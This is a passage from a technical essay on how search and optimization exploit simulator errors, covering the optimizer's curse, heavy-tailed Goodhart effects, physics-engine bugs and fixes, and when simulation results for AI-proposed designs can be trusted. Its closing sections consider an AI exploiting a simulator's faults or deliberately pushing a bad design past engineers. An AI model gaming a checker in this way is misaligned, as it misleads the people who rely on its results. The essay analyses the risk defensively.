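where $V$ is its true performance and $X$ is the simulator's error. Even if the errors average zero over all candidates, they don't average zero among the winners. A candidate can reach the top through a high $V$, a high $X$ or both, so choosing the highest $S$ favours candidates with large positive errors.

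Smith and Winkler (2006) described this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decisions based on estimates, such as choosing between investments by their expected value. Even if every estimate is correct on average, the estimate for the chosen option will on average be higher than its true value. They call this difference the expected disappointment.

The proof is short. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $k$ the one that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as $k$'s, which on average equals $k$'s true value, and no option has a higher true value than $k$. Therefore

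$$\mathbb{E}[S_w] \ge \mathbb{E}[S_k] = V_k \ge \mathbb{E}[V_w]$$

*Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces an example from the paper. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. It falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in their simulation.

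The curse is therefore worst when the options are almost equally good, as they often are late in a search, when the remaining candidates differ by only a few per cent. It most affects results like that of the solar cavity, which beat the 2012 cube by 2.9%.

### Simulation optimization bias

Robot trainers face a related problem because they seldom know a robot's exact masses, friction or motor delays. A common response is to train the policy on many versions of the simulator with different values for these settings. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the simulation optimization bias for $n$ such versions as

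$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i)\right] - \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

Here $J(\theta, \xi)$ is the score of policy $\theta$ in a simulator with settings $\xi$. The first term is the best average score training can find on the $n$ sampled versions. The second is the best average score any policy could get over all possible versions. The bias is never negative, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse, and on average it gets smaller as $n$ grows.

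Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult who doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus. The person sets the catapult's spring so that it throws them as low as possible on average. With 30 samples of the two planets, the bias is about 0.91 m.

They also trained policies to balance a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart, then ran them on real machines. Policies trained on a single version of the simulator failed in all but two of the trials with the ball. Most of the policies trained on many versions worked without further training.

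Adding more versions of the simulator doesn't help with a fault that they all share. The second term in the formula is an average over simulators, so a shared fault can raise both terms and leave the difference small. In the catapult example, both planets use the same formula for the height of the throw, and if that formula were wrong, no number of samples would reveal it. Similarly, in the PhysX stress test, making the can ten times heavier hardly changed how often the engine threw it.

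### Rare large errors and common small ones

How much harm selection does depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose first that one candidate in 10,000 triggers an artifact. The chance that $n$ independent tries include at least one such candidate is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

The chance of finding the artifact at least once is about 10% for 1,000 tries, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99.99% for 100,000. Someone who checks a few hundred random designs probably won't see it, while a large search is almost certain to find it.

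Now suppose instead that every score contains a modest, bell-shaped error. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of $n$ such errors, in standard deviations:

$$\left(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4$$

It gives 3.2 for 1,000 tries and 4.9 for a million, so a thousand times as much search increases the largest error by only about half.

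The candidate with the largest error usually isn't the winner, because the score also depends on true performance. If true performance and error are both bell-shaped, and the errors are half as spread out, error makes up on average a fifth of the winner's lead over an average candidate. The winner's score is then too high, but more search still produces a better design. Going from 1,000 tries to a million raises the winner's true performance from about 2.9 to 4.35 standard deviations above average.

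The rare artifact has the opposite effect. Suppose true performance follows a bell curve, the scores contain no other errors, and one candidate in 10,000 triggers the artifact, regardless of its true performance. Each candidate that triggers it outscores all those that don't, and the gains vary so much that true performance has no influence on which of these candidates scores highest.

| Independent tries | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's average true performance | Without the artifact |
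|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 0.0 | 4.4 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations above an average candidate. More search helps up to about 1,000 tries. After 100,000 tries, the winner has the highest score of all but is no better than a design picked at random.

In real searches, each try usually depends on the results of earlier ones, and this often helps them find exploits sooner. In the checkerboard case, every small step towards the pattern raised the score. Evolutionary searches also copy the exploits they find. In a population of 300, an exploit that starts in one individual can spread to the whole population in four generations if each survivor leaves five copies and all of them keep the exploit.

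The search by Brenner and colleagues found the floating solar panels by candidate 104. If the tries were independent, about one proposal in 150 would have to contain the panels for the search to have a 50% chance of finding them by then. Either exploits were quite common among the language model's proposals, or the search built up to this one from earlier designs. A search can also be worse than random at finding a fault, for example if an energy barrier separates its starting point from the faulty region.

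### Why false energy behaves like the rare artifact

Mathematicians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Bell-shaped errors have light tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about choosing candidates whose score $V + X$ exceeds a threshold. Both assume that the error is independent of true performance, and both have some technical conditions:

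- If the error has a sufficiently light tail and true performance has no upper limit, the average true performance of the chosen candidates rises without limit as the threshold rises.
- If the error has a heavy tail and true performance a sufficiently lighter one, the average falls back to that of candidates chosen without looking at the score.

The second result occurs in the last row of the table. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

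False energy easily produces heavy tails because it compounds. In the earlier example of a mass on a spring, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by roughly $e^{\omega^2hT}$ over a test of length $T$ when $\omega h$ is small. With a step of 0.01 seconds, doubling $\omega$ from 20 to 40 raises the energy after one second from about 50 times its initial value to almost 3 million times.

Suppose the candidates' frequencies follow one half of a bell curve, starting at zero, with spread $\sigma$. The energy grows by more than a factor $x$ if $\omega^2$ exceeds $\ln x/(hT)$. The chance of a frequency above $\omega$ falls roughly as $e^{-\omega^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the chance of growth beyond $x$ is roughly

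$$x^{-1/(2\sigma^2hT)}$$

This is a power law, which has a heavy tail, even though the distribution of the designs themselves is light-tailed. A longer test makes the tail heavier. If the score is speed, which grows with the square root of energy, the exponent doubles, but the score still follows a power law.

The false energies in the carbon search may also have followed a power law. If its model resembled the Buckingham potential, the false energy grows as $1/r^6$ when the distance $r$ between two atoms gets small. The chance that two randomly placed atoms are closer than $r$ is proportional to $r^3$, so the chance of a false energy larger than $x$ falls only as $1/\sqrt{x}$.

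Drag, safety checks and the largest number the computer can store all limit how large a simulated error can get. In practice, an error matters if the search can reach it and it is larger than the differences between designs that don't exploit errors.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how well the score correlates with true performance among the top candidates. With bell-shaped errors, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With power-law errors whose tail is heavier than that of true performance, the correlation can become negative, in which case stricter selection makes the result worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that optimization remains useful when true performance has the heavier tail.

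El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the score and true performance have a correlation of $\rho$ over all candidates, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}$$

Most engineers would be satisfied with a correlation of 0.99, but it gives $\alpha = 14\%$. By the same rule, choosing the best of 10,000 would require a correlation of about 0.999999995. The rule is too crude for setting a limit, but it shows how little one can conclude about the winner of a search from an ordinary accuracy test.

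### When bad designs have the biggest errors

In simulators, the error is often related to true performance. The brake programs that returned NaN scored high because they returned NaN, and for the same reason they couldn't have controlled a real brake. An exploit can therefore be much worse than an average candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, the true performance of the selected ones can fall without limit.

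Light tails aren't enough to prevent harm in such cases. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true performance follows a bell curve and only candidates within one standard deviation of the average have errors. Those errors also follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and twice the spread of true performance. Almost all candidates with very high scores are then mediocre ones with large errors in their favor, so further selection can't raise the winners' average true performance more than one standard deviation above the overall average.

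*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes an example where a lighter error tail makes performance fall faster because of how the error depends on true performance. The tail of the error is a useful guide, but we also need to know which designs have the large errors.

### When a higher score is worse news

Rare, large artifacts also justify Feldt's suspicion of scores that were too good. Suppose again that true performance follows a bell curve and one candidate in 10,000 triggers an artifact, but this time the artifact's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 standard deviations above average. A score of 4 is then about 130 times as likely to come from true performance as from an artifact, while a score of 6 is about 160 times as likely to come from an artifact. The candidate that scored 4 is therefore a better choice than the one that scored 6.

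According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler use Bayesian analysis, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge. If the errors and true performance both follow bell curves, and all the errors have the same spread, this pulls every score towards the average by the same proportion. That removes the expected disappointment but doesn't change which candidate wins. The analysis can rank a candidate that scored 4 above one that scored 6 only if it includes the possibility of artifacts, and few people can estimate the effect of a fault they haven't discovered yet.

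### What it would take to measure a rate

These calculations show why search finds errors, but not how often real searches return exploits. The best-known collection of cases can't be used to estimate that rate either, because researchers volunteered the stories and nobody counted the experiments that went normally. Lehman and colleagues first released it as a preprint in 2018 and described its 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, as a "greatest hits" collection. The rate would be 9% if the 90 submissions came from 1,000 experiments, but 0.09% if they came from 100,000.

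The anecdotes also cover much more than faulty simulators. Lehman and colleagues sort them into four groups, including one for legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations and another for results that resembled biology. They argue that the number and variety of the anecdotes suggest that surprises are common. That may be true, but the anecdotes are weak evidence of how often searches exploit simulated physics.

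Other biases work in the opposite direction. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. Cheney's 2013 paper on soft robots, for example, doesn't mention the vibrating ones. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, which would capture some unpublished cases but miss every exploit that nobody noticed.

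To measure how often optimizers exploit simulator errors, researchers would have to count every search, including those that ended normally. They would need to fix a detection rule in advance and have people check samples of both flagged and unflagged results. They would also have to rerun each suspected exploit with the fault removed to see whether its score depended on the fault. Since the rate depends on the number of tries, they would need to repeat all this for small and large searches.

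The audit in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* did much of this for finished robot policies. It used the same detection thresholds for every task, and the 59 object trajectories compared were identical with the monitor on and off. But it measured how often artifacts occur, not how often an optimizer finds and keeps one.

Monitoring a whole search could be slow. In the simulator that RoboTwin uses, the tool adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing time to each step. For 10,000 candidates with ten-second tests and 4-millisecond steps, it would add 52 to 81 hours. Checking only the winner would add less than half a minute and would be enough to estimate how often searches return exploits, but each search would then provide only one data point. If 100 independent searches returned no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

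## Which repairs inside the simulator have worked

Larger searches find more errors, so a simulator that works well for testing a few hundred designs may need repairs before researchers use it to test a million. They can patch known faults, run tests to expose unknown ones, or make faults harder to exploit without fixing them.

### Patching the fault

In most of the cases, researchers fixed the simulator after an exploit appeared. Sims replaced his integrator and repaired his collision code, and his creatures then evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics. The physicists who worked with Punch changed their carbon model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law.

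One difference is how much each patch covered. Sims's new integrator estimated the error at every step, so it also worked for movements that hadn't evolved yet. The physicists only stopped atoms from sharing a point, and their model may have been just as wrong for other arrangements.

Sims also had a correct theory in Newton's laws, which determine how jointed blocks move, so he only needed to solve the equations more accurately. Formulas for the forces between carbon atoms, however, are approximations that work for familiar arrangements, and a search can produce very unfamiliar ones. Quantum mechanics gives better energies, but calculating them for thousands of candidates takes far more computing time. It probably also helped that Sims maintained his own simulator, while Punch's team depended on partners who gave up after the second failure.

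Using a smaller threshold in PhysX is the patch with the best measurements. It almost eliminated the false contacts, but the engine still threw objects that really overlapped.

Patching an exploit takes little computing time, but someone has to notice it first, and this tends to get harder with each patch. A thorough search returns the highest-scoring exploit that remains, so later exploits usually involve smaller errors. For the solar panels, inspection and patching stopped when the inspectors found nothing more to fix, but smaller faults may have remained.

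### Balances, smaller steps and limits

Some tests can reveal a fault without anyone knowing what it is. One of them is an energy balance. For a step of length $h$, the program calculates

$$r = E_{t+h} - E_t - W + L$$

where $E$ is the mechanical energy of everything in the scene, $W$ the work done by motors or muscles during the step, and $L$ the energy lost to drag, friction and damping. With correct physics, $r$ is zero. A positive $r$ is free energy. It makes sense to add up $r$ over the whole test, because small gains compound.

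A momentum balance uses the rule that only outside forces can change a system's total momentum. For instance, while a robot is in the air, its centre of mass must follow the same path as a thrown stone, apart from air resistance.

Another test is to run the same design again with half the time step. If the error in the score, $X(h)$, is proportional to $h^p$, then

$$S(h) - S(h/2) \approx \left(1 - 2^{-p}\right)X(h)$$

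For a first-order method such as Euler's, $p = 1$ and the change in the score is half the original error. The formula only holds for small errors, but large ones are easy to notice. For example, when the spring oscillates at 50 radians per second, halving a step of 0.01 seconds reduces its energy after one second from about 5 billion to about 180,000 times the initial value.

The simplest test is a limit on speed or force. Taylor and Massey used a velocity check along with their count of engine warnings.

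The table shows which exploits these tests would probably have caught. The entries are inferences from how each exploit worked, because in most cases nobody reports running the tests.

| Exploit | Energy balance | Momentum balance | Half the step or cell size | Speed or force limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Self-striking jumpers | Yes | If the forces were unequal | Unclear | Possibly |
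| Vibrating soft robots | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Aircraft brake | If NaN fails the test | If NaN fails the test | No | If NaN fails the test |
| Carbon cluster | No | No | No | Probably |
| Box surfing | No | Yes | No | No |
| Flying humanoid | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Checkerboard | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stacked solar panels | Yes, for light | No | Probably not | No |

The energy balance catches more of these exploits than the other tests. It misses the checkerboard because the false stiffness is consistent with the energy the program calculates, but refining the mesh exposes it. The soft robots pass the momentum test because the floor is an outside object and can legitimately push them.

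These tests can also give false alarms. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) found that ordinary integrator drift limited their energy checks on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. The motion of another double pendulum was so chaotic that tiny differences grew until long simulations could no longer be compared. A walking robot may have the same problem when a shorter time step makes its foot land slightly earlier. Averaging over several starting positions would help separate a real loss of performance from chance.

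The extra computing time depends on how many candidates are rerun with a smaller time step. Sims kept 60 of the 300 creatures in each generation. Rerunning only those 60 with half the time step would take as much computing time as 120 ordinary tests, or 40% more per generation. Checking only the final winner takes almost no extra computing time, but by then the exploit may have spread through the population, leaving no good design to use instead.

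According to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, the widely used robot benchmarks LIBERO, RoboCasa, ManiSkill and RoboTwin don't require such checks for success. They score an episode only by its final state, regardless of the physics that led to it.

A simulator can also satisfy every balance and still mispredict how real objects behave. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded about 1,560 trials with real objects in 22 kinds of experiment, such as bouncing balls, swinging pendulums and twisted foam. They reproduced 14 of the experiments in three simulators, using measured material properties and otherwise default settings. No simulator was accurate throughout, and the largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solids. Measurements like these can expose a wrong material model, but they cover ordinary motions, and an optimizer may find errors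 in unusual ones.

### Searching for bugs automatically

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) applied it to the physics engines Brax (Google), Warp (Nvidia), Taichi, and Nimble (Stanford). Its tool, also called PHYFU, changes the starting positions and velocities in a scene and checks whether the results are physically possible.

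PHYFU's main rule is that two different starting states cannot lead to exactly the same final state under the same forces. If they do, the engine has made an error. The engines it tests also calculate gradients, so PHYFU shifts a starting state slightly and checks whether following the gradient brings the final state back to where it was. If it doesn't, the gradient is probably wrong.

Xiao and colleagues tested two scenes per engine with 10,000 inputs each and reported that 5,932 inputs, about 7% of the total, produced errors. Of these, 341 showed no clear pattern and may have been false alarms. Many inputs can trigger the same bug, so the number of bugs is much smaller. By publication, Xiao and colleagues had traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two.

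When several objects collided at once, a bug in Nimble applied each collision's impulse twice, which doubled the total momentum. A robot rewarded for throwing something far could have exploited this bug. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, much like the simulator that let Cheney's soft robots sink into the floor. A Brax user had independently complained that this error led to poor training results. Bugs in Taichi and Warp produced wrong gradients, which usually send a search in a bad direction but don't inflate a design's score.

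PHYFU's rule requires a scene without friction. With friction, two blocks can start at different speeds and still come to rest in the same place, so identical final states no longer indicate an error. The requirement rules out walking robots and most tasks in which a hand holds something. PHYFU also needs thresholds for how close two states must be to count as the same, and Xiao and colleagues had to set these by hand for each scene.

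PHYFU finds more errors when it favours starting states that are far from those that have already passed. This typically raised the number of errors found by 30% to 40%, and by 195% in one scene. Like Feldt's WiseR, PHYFU searches for faults directly. A developer could also run an ordinary optimizer with the energy imbalance $r$ as its score, to find the worst energy leaks before anyone uses the engine for design.

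Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael later tried another way of finding faults, which is to check relations that must always hold, such as the fixed length of a robot's arm or the conservation of energy in a system without friction or motors. They deliberately put 15 faults into simulators, and when the data contained no added noise, their method identified the violated relation every time. In all seven cases where a single physical constant was wrong, it also identified the constant. Simpler comparisons detected the faults too, but couldn't locate them.

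They then compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven training environments and found no changes in the simulated physics. This is reassuring about updates, but the comparison would not detect a fault that both releases share.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, argue that tools like PHYFU struggle with bugs that arise from the interaction of an engine, an application and its users. They tested whether AI models could spot physics failures in 1,000 video clips from games, half of which contained a failure. The best method classified 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but a video can't reveal a small energy gain in a plausible gait, which the balances above can detect because they use the engine's own numbers.

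### Noise that hides unreliable details

Instead of repairing a fault, a researcher can try to make it useless to the optimizer by adding noise. Jakobi and colleagues' experiments with the small Khepera robot show how much the noise level matters. Each figure below is the average score, out of 10, for how closely the simulated behaviour of five controllers matched their real behaviour.

| Noise in the simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Driving to a lamp |
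|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice the measured level | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulator without noise, one controller turned exactly 90 degrees every time and circled the arena forever. The real robot's turns were never that exact, so it drifted off course and hit obstacles on a side where its controller didn't react to them.

Too much noise created a different exploit. One controller used two light sensors, which were both barely lit when the robot faced the lamp. In the simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings up at once and drove the robot forward. The real sensors weren't noisy enough for this, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into a wall. Evolution can come to depend on noise that is always present, just as it can on other features of the simulation.

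In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), Jakobi proposed changing the simulation between trials as well as adding noise during them. The researcher chooses the few interactions that the robot needs for its task and models them roughly. The simulation varies these a little from trial to trial, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model. It varies everything else so much that no controller can rely on it.

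Jakobi tested this on a T-shaped maze. A light shone on the robot from one side of the corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side. The simulation had no junction, so once the robot had driven down one straight corridor, the program moved it into the middle of another, facing the wall. This left a wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest.

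The simulation took about 300 lines of code. A typical run covered more than 17 months of simulated driving in about four hours. Jakobi put one evolved controller on a real Khepera robot, and it turned the right way in all 60 trials. A third of the trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

This is strong evidence for one controller on one task, but the method has two drawbacks. With too much variation, no good controller evolves. The researcher also has to know which features of the simulation to vary, which Jakobi considered the hardest part. For example, Sims could have randomized his integrator's errors only if he had already suspected the integrator.

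How trials are scored also matters. Jakobi averaged each controller's score over ten trials, and no single trial could produce an enormous score, because the robot had 15 seconds to cover a short distance and earn a fixed bonus. An exploit that gains free energy has no such limit on its score. If it scores 100 in one trial and 0 in the other nine, it averages 10 and ranks above a controller that doesn't exploit errors and scores 5 every time. Ranking controllers by their worst trial would remove that advantage.

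### Predicting which behaviours will transfer

In 2012, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux introduced a method that requires a real robot but no list of unreliable details. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) explain it in *Crossing the Reality Gap* with a four-legged robot whose gait depends on two numbers. Each gait was scored by how far the robot walked in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the gaits that scored best in simulation covered an average of 1,294 mm there, but 411 mm on the real robot.

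The gait had only two parameters, so the researchers could map nearly every possible gait by running 5,500 tests on the real robot and another 5,500 in simulation. The simulation had four separate regions of high scores, and only one of them overlapped with good gaits on the real robot. In that region, the simulated and real gaits looked alike, so the simulator was useful as long as the search stayed there.

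Their method steers the search there with about ten real tests:

1. The program tests a few simulated gaits on the real robot and records how far the real path differs from the simulated one.
2. From these results, it predicts the mismatch for every other gait, based on the distance walked, the robot's average height and its final heading in simulation.
3. The search looks for gaits with both a high simulated score and a small predicted mismatch.
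4. Every 20 generations, the program tests the gait that differs most from the others on the real robot and updates its predictions.

Learning where a simulator fails can be much easier than correcting it. Mouret and colleagues mention simulated robots that jump unrealistically high when they hit the ground. A program can reject them with a limit on height, without a better contact model. A similar limit on frequency could have excluded Sims's twitching swimmers, and the program could have learned that limit from a few failures.

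The gaits found this way covered similar distances in simulation and reality, and went further on the real robot than those from any other method in the comparison, including one that skipped the simulator and used 20 tests on the robot. The method missed the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 mm, because it avoids regions where it predicts that simulation and reality will differ.

Ten real tests were enough when the search varied only two numbers and the robot's body was fixed. A search that also changes the body would require building a new robot for each real test, and a more complicated controller might fail in ways that three measurements can't distinguish.

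### Varying the simulator's settings

Domain randomization extends Jakobi's idea to modern machine learning. During training, it varies colours, textures and lighting for tasks that depend on vision, and masses, friction and similar settings for tasks that depend on movement and contact. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (Collins, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes Jakobi's targeted noise as the most notable early attempt to cross the reality gap, and domain randomization as the most popular approach in machine learning by 2020.

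Randomization can work well on hardware, as Muratore and colleagues found with their ball-balancing robot. But a policy that must handle many unrealistic settings takes longer to train, and randomization isn't always necessary. After Lupu and colleagues corrected the simulated contacts, all ten policies they tested on their real ant robot in 2026 walked in the right direction without randomization.

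Varying masses and friction does not necessarily remove an error that every version of the simulator shares. In the soft-robot example, with a step of 2 milliseconds, the simulated foot left the floor with nine times the energy it landed with. A foot 30% heavier leaves with about four times the energy, and one 30% lighter with about 22 times. Friction has no effect on a vertical bounce. Every version therefore rewards bouncing, and training on all of them would favour a robot that bounces. Varying the time step would help more, because the energy gain almost disappears at 0.1 milliseconds.

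Collins and colleagues tried to narrow the reality gap by tuning simulator settings to match recordings of a real robot arm. They used an evolutionary search to adjust at least 31 settings, including masses, friction and the time step, in five physics engines, three of them versions of Bullet. Tuning reduced the error in all ten tasks, most of which involved moving an object. With default settings, PyBullet had errors of about 491 and 503 in two tasks, probably because the simulated object flew far away, while the other engines' errors stayed below 0.7. After tuning, PyBullet had the lowest error of all the engines in both tasks, about 0.05.

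But the best settings for one task didn't necessarily suit the others. The lowest errors add up to 0.62 when each of the ten tasks has its own settings, and to 1.74 when all ten share one set. The settings should differ somewhat, since the objects differed in weight and material. But the tuning may also have produced unrealistic values that compensate for errors in the contact model and would fail again in a new task.

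A second engine that calculates contact differently makes a shared error easier to expose. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained controllers in one engine and tested them in others, using 100 training runs for each combination. In one pendulum task with a maximum score of 200, controllers trained in PyBullet averaged 182 there but 2.4 in MuJoCo. Those trained in MuJoCo averaged 199 there and 112 in PyBullet.

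A failure in the second engine doesn't prove that a controller exploited the first. Controllers trained in MuJoCo with a different method scored 17 in MuJoCo and 105 in PyBullet, so the two versions of the task probably differed in difficulty. Xiao and colleagues decided against comparing engines because engines can legitimately use different material models and integrators. Success in both engines is more informative, but it doesn't rule out a shared fault. Brax's developers described the contact error that PHYFU found as one of the big problems in most simulators.

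## What the cases predict for AI designs checked only in simulation

Even a well-repaired simulator contains some errors, which limits how far a design that does well in it can be trusted. Suppose an AI proposes a device and engineers find that it meets the specification in a simulator, but nobody builds it. How much more likely does the simulation result make it that the device would work?

Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, makes the question exact:

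$$\frac{P(\text{works} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{fails})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{works})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{fails})}$$

The odds that a device works after passing the simulator equal the odds before the test multiplied by the pass rate of working devices divided by the pass rate of faulty ones. Suppose one proposed device in ten would work, and the simulator passes 90% of the working devices and 1% of the faulty ones. A pass then raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:1, which is a 91% chance that the device works.

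If the specification is so demanding that only one proposal in 10,000 would work, and the simulator's pass rates stay the same, the chance that a passing device works drops to less than 1%. The chance would be higher if the simulator's errors were all small, because fewer bad designs would pass a demanding test. But errors can be enormous, as with the disconnected beam whose calculated stiffness was almost three million times too high.

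How often bad designs pass also depends on how the AI produced them. The AI may have used the engineers' simulator to search for designs, it may never have had access to that simulator, or it may be trying to get a bad design accepted.

### Searching against the same simulator

If the AI has already tested its design in the engineers' simulator, running it there again adds no information. The design will pass whether or not it works, so the last ratio in the formula is 1. The engineers can only go by what they know about the search, and the cases suggest an argument for being suspicious:

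1. The simulator scores some designs far higher than they deserve.
2. The search can reach some of those designs.
3. The search prefers them to designs that work.
4. Nobody notices before the engineers accept the design.

The first premise is probably true of most simulators, but to very different degrees. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) ran the same navigation software on simulated robots and on a real one. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, largely because the simulated robots had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls. Better simulator settings raised the correlation to 0.844. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares several simulators for testing robot policies and concludes that how well a simulated test predicts reality depends mainly on the simulator's fidelity.

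The second premise is weaker than the cases suggest. In *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators*, Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022) optimized designs against neural networks trained to imitate conventional simulators. The designs performed well when scored in the conventional simulators, even though such networks can be badly wrong about unfamiliar designs and an optimizer could exploit those errors. For a wing with ten adjustable points, a specialized optimizer reached a drag coefficient of 0.01902. Optimizing against a single network gave 0.01919, and averaging the gradients of five networks lowered that to 0.01898. The method also worked for a landscape with 625 adjustable heights that had to steer water into pools.

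These results show that a gradient search through an imperfect simulator doesn't always end in an exploit. Bounds on the wing's shape ruled out absurd candidates, such as an infinitely thin wing, and the averaging presumably cancelled some of the networks' individual errors. But Allen and colleagues didn't build any of the designs, and the conventional simulators have faults too. In one simulator, water particles sometimes got stuck between the segments of a tool. The network, which had learned from simpler scenes without this problem, gave more plausible results.

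Whether the third premise holds depends on when the search stops. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 passes and would work in reality, and one in 10,000 passes only because of an error. A search that tries independent candidates and stops at the first pass returns an exploit about 9% of the time. If it instead tries 100,000 candidates and returns the one with the highest score, it will almost certainly return an exploit if exploits outscore everything else. Stopping early helps less when a gradual path leads to the exploit, as it did for the checkerboard, because the first candidate to pass may already rely on the error.

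As for the fourth premise, people discovered most of the known exploits by looking at the design, doubting the score or running a further test. If a process reports only "pass", they can't look at the design or question the score. All four premises are plausible for a robot hand optimized for days in a contact engine, but much less plausible for a wing with ten adjustable points.

### When the AI has never used the simulator

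An AI that has never run the engineers' simulator can't have chosen designs because they exploit that simulator's errors, so passing a test in it is evidence that the design works. A design can still benefit from an error by chance. For example, the robot policy LingBot-VA often triggered the false contact in PhysX without being rewarded for it. But that error mostly caused failures, and a bad design would need an error in its favour to pass.

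Many simulators also share approximations, such as treating hard objects as perfectly rigid or checking for contact once per time step. A checkerboard structure would pass in any program that used one four-node element per square. An AI trained in one simulator could therefore produce designs that exploit another. This doesn't always happen, since the pendulum controllers that did well in PyBullet mostly failed in MuJoCo.

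An AI could also learn about a simulator's errors from its published code. The coding agent that Brenner and colleagues used found errors in the published code of their solar simulator, and a model that can do this could also produce designs that exploit such errors. Language models may also have learned about faults in widely used engines from bug reports and forums. No known case shows a model designing an exploit from code alone, but engineers who use a public simulator can't be sure that the AI knows nothing about it.

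Designers can make the test more independent by changing the numerical method. *Near-unity quantum interference of transverse spatial modes* (2025) gives a small example with devices that split light between two outputs. When the designers rechecked one device on a different simulation grid, the wavelength at which the two outputs were equal had shifted from the intended one. The shift was harmless in this case, but repeating the original calculation wouldn't have revealed it.

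### Designs meant to fail

In *Rigid Body Adversarial Attacks*, Ramakrishnan, Levin and Jacobson (2025) deliberately searched for objects that a simulator would get wrong. A rigid-body simulator describes an object by its outer shape and ten numbers for its mass, its centre of mass and how the mass is spread around that centre. Two objects with the same shape and numbers move identically in the simulator, even if they have different materials inside.

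Ramakrishnan and colleagues took a reference object and divided it into small tetrahedra. They then let an optimizer choose the stiffness, density and Poisson's ratio of each piece, and whether an inner piece was solid or empty. The optimizer had to keep the outer shape and the ten numbers the same while maximizing

$$\int_{\Omega} \left\| q_{\text{adv}}(t_{\text{end}}) - q_{\text{ref}}(t_{\text{end}}) \right\|^2 dV$$

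where $q_{\text{adv}}$ and $q_{\text{ref}}$ are the positions of the altered and the reference object at the end of a simulation that allows objects to deform. All the materials had to be stiff enough that an engineer might reasonably treat them as rigid, with most examples ranging from ABS plastic to tungsten carbide. The ball in one example had 9,056 pieces, so the optimizer could adjust tens of thousands of values while matching only ten numbers.

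Bullet, a rigid-body engine, simulated the reference objects, and PolyFEM, which computes deformation, simulated the altered ones. The last column of the table shows a control, in which PolyFEM simulated a uniform, extremely stiff version of each object.

| Scene | Reference object, rigid | Altered object, deformable | Uniform stiff object, deformable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball thrown at a basketball hoop | Goes in | Bounces off the rim and out | Goes in |
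| Rabbit figure bounced towards a bin | Lands in the bin | Hits the rim | Lands in the bin |
| Cube dropped on a stack of three | Stack stays up | Top cube falls | Stack stays up |
| Star bouncing off two surfaces | Reference path | About 8° off | About 2° off |
| Bat hitting a ball | Reference path | About 5° off | About 2° off |

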